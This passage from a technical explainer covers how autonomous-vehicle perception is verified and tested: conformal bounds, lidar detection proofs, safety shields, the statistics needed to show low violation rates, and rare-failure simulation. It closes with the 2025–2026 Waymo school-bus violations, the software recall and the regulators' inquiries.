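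Geng and colleagues reduce the work by merging similar paths into one larger set. When they kept at most 25 paths at a time, verification took 49 hours, but the distance from the wall that they could prove fell to 9 centimetres. Allowing 50 paths brought it back to almost 20 centimetres.

### When a detection is missing altogether

A bound on distance error helps little if the detector misses the obstacle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead bound how often a detector reports an obstacle at each distance. They then compute the range in which the probability of avoiding a collision must lie.

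They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 90 of 100 images taken at 20 to 25 metres. A 95% confidence interval for its detection rate then runs from about 82% to 95%. This describes the average for the bin, but the rate is probably lower at 25 metres than at 20. They estimate the change across the bin from a curve fitted to all the data, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. If the change is 6 percentage points, the interval becomes 76% to 100%. Narrow bins need little widening but contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals start out wider. More bins also require higher confidence in each, because any one of the intervals could be wrong.

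A model checker is a program that works through the possible sequences of detections, misses and braking. It finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop, allowing for any detection rate within each interval.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this with emergency braking and a version of YOLO11 in CARLA. They collected 181,000 images while approaching a parked car at 6 metres a second, then ran 500 braking tests from 50 metres away at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The car crashed in 330 of them, so the measured probability of safety was 34%. The computed range contained this probability for every bin width they tried. An earlier method that used the detection rates without confidence intervals never did, and it overestimated the car's safety.

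The mathematical guarantee holds only if the fitted curve does not underestimate how much the detection rate changes within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this condition largely held in their tests, and they leave its theory to future work. The 181,000 images also came from only 500 approaches to the same red car, so they provide much less evidence than 181,000 independent images would.

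A bigger concern for real roads is the model's assumption that detection in each frame is independent of the other frames. Under this assumption, a detection rate of at least 76% makes the chance of missing an obstacle in ten consecutive frames less than one in a million. But if the detector cannot recognise certain obstacles at all, up to 24% of obstacles could go undetected in all ten frames. Kaul and colleagues found that real detectors do miss the same vehicle for many seconds. Engineers should therefore measure runs of misses and include them in the model, for instance by making the chance of a miss depend on whether the detector also missed the obstacle in the previous frame.

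### When new data stop resembling the calibration data

A conformal bound holds only if the new drive is exchangeable with the calibration drives, meaning that every order in which the drives could have occurred is equally likely. Drives sampled at random from the same roads, weather and season, with the same car and software, meet this condition. Many ordinary changes break it:

- The first snow arrives after a summer of calibration.
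- A workshop replaces the camera or mounts it at a slightly different angle.
- The operator opens service in a city with different road markings.
- The developer retrains the perception model and keeps the old bound.

Changing the planner also breaks the condition, even if perception stays the same. If the new planner drives closer to parked vehicles than the one used for calibration, the perception system receives different views and makes different errors.

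Geng and colleagues trained the perception network in their Mountain Car test on sharp images and ran it on blurred ones, which they present as a check under changed conditions. The calibration drives had the same blur as the test drives. The result therefore shows that calibration can account for a known weakness in a network, but not that the bound would hold if blur first appeared after calibration.

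A developer can monitor the bound after release by labelling a sample of drives. If the bound is expected to fail in 5% of drives but fails in 12 out of 100, the developer should recalibrate it or restrict where the car drives. Chance alone would produce at least that many failures less than 1% of the time, if the original calibration set was large. Because this check happens after the drives, it can't protect the drive in which conditions first change.

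### What a runtime monitor can catch

A runtime monitor checks a requirement during the drive and reacts when the car breaks it or is about to. It can evaluate temporal formulas on the perception model's output, compare sensors, or flag images unlike the training data. For the school bus rule, it could hold the brakes while the perception model reports flashing lights, which would stop the planner from driving off too early. However, if the perception model misses the lights, the monitor receives the same faulty report and won't hold the brakes.

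To catch an obstacle that the driving system missed, the monitor needs a source of information that doesn't fail in the same way. One option is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified system with a simple, verified one that takes over in danger. Bansal and colleagues propose using it in cars, with a learned model handling the general driving task and a simple lidar algorithm checking for solid obstacles in the car's path.

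The simple system has much less to do because it doesn't need to know whether an obstacle is a pedestrian or a fallen load. Bansal and colleagues require it to report only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It may underestimate the distance, but any overestimate must stay within a fixed limit.

### A lidar detector with a proved range

Bansal and colleagues analyse Depth Clustering, an algorithm that detects obstacles from lidar data without machine learning. A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form a level line. If the line suddenly rises by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

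The geometry of the lidar beams determines what the algorithm can detect. Suppose the lidar is 2.184 metres above the road, one beam points 6.0 degrees down, and the next points 5.7 degrees down. The first beam reaches the road at 20.8 metres. If an upright obstacle stands at 21 metres, the second beam hits it about 9 centimetres above the road. The line between these two points rises at about 22 degrees, which is steep enough for the algorithm to mark an obstacle.

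If the obstacle is 21.5 metres away, the second beam hits it only 4 centimetres above the road, and the line rises at 3 degrees, which the algorithm accepts as road. The third beam would hit at 15 centimetres. If the obstacle is at least that tall, two beams land on its vertical face and the algorithm detects it. A box 10 centimetres tall is therefore detected at 21 metres and missed at 21.5. Because the minimum detectable height jumps like this, Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the jumps and use it as the minimum height for each distance. Using the beam angles of a real lidar, they found that this height stayed below half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range. A standing child is well above that height, but someone lying in the road may not be.

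The proof assumes that every beam that hits a solid surface returns a signal. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can break this assumption, as can highly reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it (17 centimetres at 75 metres), and its surface must be steeper than 10 degrees. At least one beam must reach the road in front of the obstacle, so the guarantee starts 6.7 metres from this sensor. Extensions of the proof cover sloping roads, raised obstacles and small errors in measured distance.

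Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset, all in clear weather.

| Obstacles in the test | Number |
|---|---|
| All labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Not too close for the sensor | 93,030 |
| Could collide with the car before it stops | 7,565 |
| Detected, by automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Unmatched because the label was too large or misplaced | 153 |
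| Unmatched because the algorithm split one vehicle into two | 10 |
| Remaining misses | 0 |

The zero rate depends on the researchers' judgement of 163 cases. Their explanations are plausible, since human labels often contain errors, but counting all 163 as misses would give a rate of 2.2%. An independent review of those cases would remove much of the uncertainty about the rate.

The study did not measure false alarms, so how often the algorithm would brake needlessly is unknown. An algorithm that does not take into account what an object is may stop the car for a cardboard box or a cloud of exhaust. If it raised one false alarm in every 10,000 frames, a car processing ten frames a second would brake needlessly about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three detections in a row would remove most brief false alarms, but at 50 km/h the car would travel another 2.8 metres during the two extra frames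 before braking. A developer can measure the false alarm rate by running the algorithm on ordinary drives with its brake command disconnected and counting how often it would have stopped the car without good reason.

The lidar detector also does not cover traffic rules. It can detect the body of a school bus but not its flashing lights. Rain can invalidate the proof, so the guarantee may not hold on wet roads, where the car takes longer to stop. The system then needs a lower speed or another sensor.

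### Shields that restrict the planner

A shield blocks actions that could lead to danger. Before the drive, engineers compute which actions are acceptable in each possible state of the vehicle. An action is acceptable if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is below a limit, assuming the best choices afterwards. During the drive, the planner may choose only acceptable actions.

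An ordinary shield relies on the perception model's estimate of the current state, so a wrong estimate can lead it to allow a dangerous action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate with a conformal set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. For example, if a vehicle could be near the left or right edge of its path, the shield might block both turns and allow the vehicle only to go straight.

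Scarbro and colleagues tested this on aircraft taxiing, using a small simulated robot as the aircraft. The network reads a camera image and chooses among 15 combinations of position and heading. The conformal shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with an ordinary shield. Its drawback was that the robot could get stuck when no action was acceptable for every combination in the set. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

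Lower coverage avoids stuck states but weakens the protection. If coverage is 95% for each image and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 sets in a 30-step run contain the true state is 21%. With 99.5% coverage, the chance rises to 86%.

The proof in the paper applies to a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

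1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest limit λ that Scarbro and colleagues tested was 0.1. Over 30 steps, the formula then allows a failure probability of up to 96%, which is too high to be a useful assurance. Lowering λ to 0.001 would reduce the bound to 3%, but the shield would block more actions and probably leave the vehicle stuck more often.

When perception is imperfect, even the safety of a single step remains unproved. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their sets on images from random positions, but the shield changes which positions the vehicle reaches, so the new images may not resemble the calibration data. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating, and repeating, but have not yet shown that this restores the guarantee.

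They suggest that a stuck vehicle take another reading, halt or call a human operator. A taxiing aircraft can usually wait, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres before its next frame, and stopping in a live lane can cause a rear-end collision. The car's developer would therefore have to test the fallback manoeuvre as carefully as the shield. The developer could measure how often the car performs that manoeuvre from the rate of stuck states on ordinary roads, and use labels of the true scene to count how many of those stops were unnecessary.

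## How much testing a low violation rate takes

Where no proof applies, a developer has to estimate from tests how often the car breaks a requirement. A test with no violations is easy to overrate. A car that runs one in every 10,000 red lights will get through 1,000 of them without a violation about nine times out of ten.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the car breaks a requirement with probability p each time it meets the relevant hazard, and the encounters are independent. The chance that n encounters in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a violation rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough encounters to bring that chance down to 5%:

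(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After n clean encounters, the upper bound on the rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters with no violations. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 47,000 encounters, because the chance of seeing at most one violation in n encounters at a violation rate of p, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, falls to 5% when np reaches 4.74.

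| Violations in the test | Upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |

The 95% means that a car with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass such a test only one time in 20. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The developer also has to fix the number of encounters in advance. A developer who plans for 30,000, sees one violation and then continues to 47,400 has given the car two chances to pass. A car with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

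### Encounters, not kilometres

Suppose a car meets a school bus with flashing lights once every 500 kilometres. If it drives a million kilometres without a violation, it will have had 2,000 such encounters, which is only enough to show that its violation rate is below about 1 in 670 encounters. Reaching 30,000 encounters would take 15 million kilometres, and motorway driving would add almost none.

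Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define the unit more narrowly, as one decision by a monitor that allows or stops what the planner proposes. They count these decisions within one "slice" of operation, such as dry daytime driving through a signalised junction at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. At ten decisions a second, a car would produce the 50,000 decisions in their illustrative log in under an hour and a half, mostly in situations that barely differ from the one before. They accept that the decisions are only approximately independent. For the school bus rule, one whole approach to one bus is a safer unit.

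Repeated scenes weaken the count in the same way. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough effective number of encounters:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants of each scene, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If 30,000 encounters are 300 scenes with 100 variants each, and all variants of a scene always have the same outcome, the test gives only as much information as 300 independent encounters, and the bound is 1%. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is equivalent to only about 2,750. The developer can't estimate ρ from violations if the test has none, but can estimate it from a graded measure, such as the distance at which the car first detects each pedestrian.

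*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a test record with no failures may come from a system whose outcomes tend to repeat, even one that fails more often than claimed. In some of its cases, confidence can eventually grow higher after isolated failures than it could without them, presumably because a failure followed by successes is evidence that outcomes don't tend to repeat.

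Each software update restarts the count of clean encounters. If a developer collects 30,000 clean encounters over six releases, 5,000 on each, the latest release's own tests support an upper bound of only 1 in 1,700 on its violation rate. The earlier encounters can help if the developer has separate evidence that the update did not make the relevant behaviour worse. Rerunning the old scenes is a good way to catch new faults, but it is poor evidence of a low rate if the developer has already corrected the model on those scenes.

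### Adding confidence from before the test

An assessor rarely starts with no evidence at all. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could cut the failure-free driving needed to a feasible amount. Salako and Muhammad use a cautious version of Bayesian inference, the method of updating a belief as evidence arrives. The assessor states a confidence a that the violation rate is no higher than a target t. After n clean encounters, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief that the rate is at most b is

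a(1 − t)ⁿ / [ a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The formula requires about 8,300 clean encounters, compared with 30,000 without prior confidence. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, it requires about 32,700, so the prior does not reduce the testing needed.

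After a single violation, the assessor also has to state the lowest violation rate the car could have. If that rate is 1 in a million, the same method requires about 54,000 encounters in total, more than the 47,400 required by the simple bound. If the assessor allows for a car that never fails, no number of further encounters without a violation restores the confidence. This is because the method always uses the least favourable belief, which here is that a good car never fails, so one violation rules out that the car is good.

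Salako and Muhammad found that poor records can hide this problem by supporting a more optimistic claim than detailed records would. Their monitor can fail by stopping the planner needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor who has logged only "one failure" can return to 95% confidence after more decisions without a failure. An assessor who knows the type of failure cannot do so if they have set a minimum failure rate only for the two types combined, because a good monitor might fail only in the other way, in which case this monitor is not a good one. Assessors can avoid this by recording the type of every failure and justifying a minimum rate for each type.

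### Reaching rare failures in simulation

Simulation makes encounters easier to produce, but simply repeating them still takes too long to find very rare crashes. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of images and causes a crash only if it misses 20 in a row. If the misses are independent, a crash happens once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

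The method starts with a perception error model, a small model that uses facts such as an object's distance, its type and how much of it is hidden to predict how likely the real detector is to find it. The simulator already has those facts, so it can use the predicted probability to randomly choose a hit or a miss without rendering an image. This also avoids testing the detector on artificial images, which it might handle differently from real ones.

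The simulator then uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous misses more common than in reality and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames and three misses in a row cause a crash. The true crash probability is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs produce one crash on average and often none. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, about 125 of 1,000 runs crash. The tester then weights each crash by (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008, the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate is 125 × 0.008 / 1,000, again 1 in 1,000, but its typical error is about 8%, compared with 100% for the ordinary runs.

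Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted their error model to the results of YOLOv3, a camera detector, on 37,498 obstacles in KITTI photographs. In the CARLA simulator, a car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, until the one in front braked. They trained the sampler in ten rounds of 100 runs. After each round, it selected the most dangerous runs and made the misses in them more likely. By the end, it left the probability of detection almost unchanged at harmless distances and lowered it where a miss would cause a crash. They repeated the procedure ten times.

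| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection at random, 50% | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection at random, 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The gain over plain sampling is very large, since 10,000 runs without a crash show only that the probability is below 3 in 10,000. But a sampler can produce many crashes and still give a poor estimate. The 50% sampler produced the most crashes, but most of them would almost never happen, and its estimate was lower than the learned sampler's by a factor of about 10³³. The estimate also looked precise, because its standard error was less than a fifth of its value. To guard against this, a tester can first make the detector bad enough for plain sampling to find crashes, then check that both methods give the same answer.

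Nobody can check the figure of 5 in 10¹⁵ directly, and it should not be read as a real crash rate, because the simulation draws each frame's result independently for a given scene. If the detector persistently failed to recognise just one vehicle in 100,000, the crash probability would be about two billion times the estimate. Kaul and colleagues found real misses that lasted many seconds. A lorry can also hide the same stretch of road for as long as the car follows it. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) found that realistic lidar misses misled a traffic-signal controller more than random ones did, although the average number of detected vehicles was similar.

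Too little data is another weak point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data, and recommends quantifying the uncertainty. This uncertainty matters especially for long runs of misses, because an error in the miss rate compounds with each miss. If the true rate is 2% instead of 1%, 20 misses in a row are about a million times more likely. The error model in the 2022 study predicted detections only modestly better than a guess based on the average rate, and it had no information about weather or time of day.

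A developer can test an error model on drives not used to fit it, checking whether its average miss rate and the lengths of its runs of consecutive misses match the real ones. The developer can also refit the model on different samples of drives to see how much the crash estimate changes. For tests that use rendered images, the developer can rebuild recorded encounters in the simulator and compare the distances at which the detector first reports each real object and its rendered version.

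Later error models represent more of these patterns. *EMPERROR* (2024) learns to imitate a particular detector, whose errors can depend on an object's position, nearby objects and the map. It then searches for plausible errors that push a planner towards a violation.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied rare-failure search to a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the lorry while the simulator added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to cause collisions through errors that are likely to occur, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which learns to generate a range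 of dangerous errors, produced collisions in about 3% of runs.

The method with fewer collisions may be more useful here. Its errors were far more probable under the noise model, and its collisions were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat one pattern. Warner and colleagues classed five of the method's nine collisions as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because the lorry could not have braked hard enough to prevent them.

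Neither percentage is a crash rate. The only bound on the crash rate comes from the 2,000 clean plain runs, which put it below 0.15% per cut-in under the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues chose those errors as a limit that a sensor should meet and did not measure a real sensor. The errors shift a vehicle's position but never remove the vehicle, so a sensor within the position limit could still cause crashes by missing vehicles.

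### From missed objects to crashes

A missed vehicle causes a crash only if the car would have had to react to it. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, express this as

crash rate = rate of severe misses × probability of a dangerous situation

A severe miss is one that could lead to serious or fatal injuries. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by the crash rate. The probability of a dangerous situation comes from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or a collision was less than five seconds away.

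| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would cause a crash. A miss in the slowest traffic is the most likely to cause one, because vehicles there follow one another more closely.

Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. For a target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, the model allows one severe miss in 20,000 hours. Showing that rate would take 60,000 hours of testing with no severe misses, or six million kilometres at 100 km/h. Showing the crash rate directly would take 300,000 hours, five times as long.

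Oboril and colleagues also worked forwards, from the misses of a lidar-only research detector to a crash rate. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted every frame as a separate miss, or about 12 an hour, and calculated a crash every 0.4 hours. Counting the three events instead gives a crash about every 2.3 hours. Both crash rates are far too high for a road vehicle, but the choice of unit changes the result by a factor of almost six. Three events are also compatible with any true event rate from about 0.4 to 6.3 an hour.

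The multiplication assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Heavy rain could make both misses and dangerous situations more common. A developer can check this by measuring the miss rate separately in dangerous situations, and should use that figure if it is higher.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) instead models a drive as a sequence of hazards that the car detects at once, detects late or never detects. At motorway speeds in the HighD dataset, a new hazard appeared about 18 seconds after the previous one ended. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the model gives an almost 2% chance of a crash in 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. Overlooking five times as many raises this to 8%.

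Those hours contain about 1.5 million hazards, and the car overlooks about 150 of them. The result is only around 2% because Popov and colleagues assumed that an overlooked hazard leads to a crash roughly once in 10,000 times. They had no data for that rate and varied it over a narrow range. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the car would have more than one crash on average in those hours.

In the same model, how long a car overlooks a hazard hardly matters. This result follows from the assumption that a crash is as likely after a delay of 0.8 seconds as after 3.2 seconds, even though a car at 100 km/h travels 67 metres further during the longer delay. The result therefore doesn't justify relaxing a required detection distance.

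In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model fast and slow driving separately, both at intersections and between them. When the probability of overlooking a hazard was the same in every condition, misses during fast driving between intersections raised the risk of a serious crash the most, followed by misses during fast driving at intersections. They recommend improving perception in that order. Misses between intersections probably matter more because cars brake more often there. In the data, fast cars went from steady driving to braking 2,870 times between intersections and twice inside them.

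This ranking leaves out pedestrians because the model covers only crashes between four-wheeled vehicles. In the model, driving below 54 km/h counts as slow and causes only minor crashes, but a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h will probably kill or seriously injure them. Slow driving at intersections may therefore deserve a much higher priority in a city than it has in the model.

In the 2025 model, failures of the driving policy, which covers planning and safety monitors, add far more crash risk than missed hazards do. If the car detects every hazard but the policy fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a serious crash in 9,100 hours is 1.2%. If the car misses one hazard in 1,000 but the policy is nearly perfect, the chance is only 0.1%. The two rates are not directly comparable, as Popov and colleagues acknowledge, and the model assumes that the car usually recovers after a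 late detection. The result is still a good reason not to spend the whole test budget on perception.

Sparse data affects this model too. Of its 56 possible changes between driving conditions, seven never occurred in the recordings and four occurred only one to four times. Some of the missing changes are physically impossible, but the others may only be rare. For those, a developer can replace each zero with its upper bound and see whether the ranking changes. Popov and colleagues point out that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its crash rate precisely, the measured rate is more certain than the model's prediction. The model is most useful earlier, when a developer has to divide an allowable failure rate between perception and planning.

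### Finding the conditions a test leaves out

An overall rate can hide conditions that the test barely covered. Situation coverage starts from a list of the conditions in which a requirement must hold and counts the tests in each. Suppose a car passes 30,000 pedestrian encounters without a violation:

| Condition | Clean encounters | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
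| Day, wet | 4,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Night, dry | 1,470 | 1 in 490 |
| Night, wet | 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| Fog | 0 | None |

The overall bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to roads with the same mix of conditions as the tests. It doesn't support any claim about fog, and it would still hold if the car failed one in 20 encounters on wet nights. The developer can test more in the conditions with few tests, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

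Shahbeigi and colleagues describe how to build such a list for camera faults. Experts name the factors, divide each into states such as "none", "low" and "high", and note which factors occur together. Software then generates the combinations and removes those that contradict the notes. Each remaining combination becomes a condition in which the detector must meet its requirement.

Testing the five groups of factors separately would take only 252 situations, but none would combine a scratched lens with low light, because these belong to different groups. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few dozen situations that include every pair of states at least once. Running each situation once would expose only gross failures, so the developer would still need many encounters in the combinations that matter most.

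The paper is a proposal without test results, so it does not show that the grid finds more failures than random testing. Its list omits unusual effects, such as reflections that create ghost objects. It also omits faults that only slow the camera or drop frames, because these leave the content of each image intact. Dropped frames belong on the list for a requirement on detection distance, since they delay the tracker in confirming an object.

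A test grid covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. To approximate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen, a developer can sort encounters from ordinary driving into kinds, count the kinds that appear exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of encounters. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 kinds appear once among 1,000 encounters, the chance is about 1.2%. That is 120 times the violation rate of 1 in 10,000 that the developer wants to claim, so if the car failed in even one in 100 of these new encounters, those failures alone would exceed the claimed rate.

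## Tracing violations on public roads and checking the repair

Public roads contain situations that no test covered, so some violations first appear in service. The developer then has to find which part of the system failed, repair it and show that the repair works. For a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus, an engineer can work through four questions:

| Question | What the car's log shows if the answer is no |
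|---|---|
| Did the perception model detect the bus? | The scene description contains no bus, or the bus appears too late |
| Did it read the signals correctly? | The scene description has the signals off while they are on |
| Did the planner apply the rule? | The signals are on in the scene description, but the plan leads past the bus |
| Did the planner keep the car stopped? | The car stops, then moves off while the signals are still on |

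All four failures look much the same to someone watching from the street, but a better perception model can prevent only those in the first two rows. To confirm a diagnosis, the engineer can rerun the scene with the true value in place of the faulty output, as in the simulation tests of signs and lights.

### The Atlanta incident

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting students off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the car stopped at first. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove down the other side past the stop arm.

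NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its position. If so, better recognition of flashing lights would not have helped. The car needed a rule for a stopped school bus whose signals are out of view, such as treating them as active until it can see that they are off. Waymo's explanation fits the start of the manoeuvre better than the end, when the car drove past the extended stop arm.

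In its letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that can settle such questions. For each incident, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move. It also asked how the system detects stopped school buses, when remote staff may let a car proceed, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

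### The recall

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo's software has a feature that stops the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions, in a software release of 20 August that it deployed widely in mid-September. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could now conclude that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car out of the way.

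On this account, the car stopped for the bus, as the rule requires, but did not stay stopped. The fault started in prediction and led the planner to put the wrong rule first, so better detection of buses would not have fixed it. After Waymo's repair, the planner gives staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

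When Waymo announced the recall, it called its fixes sufficient and declined a request from officials in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

There were already signs that this fault was not the only one. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the Austin school district's count from the first week of classes in August 2025, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count goes back to May. Any violations before the August release must have had a different cause, which a repair aimed at the new conflict might not fix. The Austin district also said that at least five of its cases came after 17 November, when every affected car had the fix. On 19 December, one car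 drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

### A remote worker answers "No"

The best-documented violation after the repair happened in Austin on 12 January 2026 and had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

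At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear and dry weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street with two lanes each way and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo car did.

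The car had evidently detected something that might be a school bus, since it stopped and sent a query about one. But it lacked a reliable reading of the signals, and the person who was supposed to supply one answered incorrectly. That answer gave the planner no basis for applying the school bus rule. An engineer could replay the event with "Yes" in place of "No" to check whether the car would then have waited.

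The published account does not explain why the worker answered "No". The video may have been unclear, or the worker may have looked between two flashes or taken the passing cars as a sign that the way was clear. The question also combines two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on would at least show which fact the worker got wrong.

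The car could also treat the two answers differently. If its own perception model gives even a modest probability that the signals are active, a single "No" shouldn't be enough to release the brakes. With this rule, the car will sometimes stop behind an ordinary parked bus and block traffic.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its inquiry also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a different make of bus on a special-needs route.

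### The recall query

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo said the repair was complete. The agency will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

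Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It had said earlier that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. The query was still open on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The timing of the incidents alone does not show whether the repair worked. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the query opened almost 51 weeks after the rollout ended. If there were 10 violations in those first eight weeks and 15 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most would have come after the repair, even though the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds, from 1.25 to 0.42. The repaired car would still sometimes break the rule.

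The violations after the repair could also have causes other than the recalled fault. In that case, the repair worked as Waymo designed it, but the car still failed the requirement. NHTSA can tell these possibilities apart only by tracing each later incident to its cause.

### Violations per encounter

The published counts differ because they cover different things:

| Number | What it counts | Reported by |
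|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, up to 14 November 2025 | Waymo, in the recall filing |
| 23 | Austin violations by late January 2026 | Austin school district, in Blad |
| 9 | Atlanta violations from May 2025 to late January 2026 | Atlanta schools, in Blad |
| 8 | Austin citations listed in the recall query | NHTSA, in the query's opening document |

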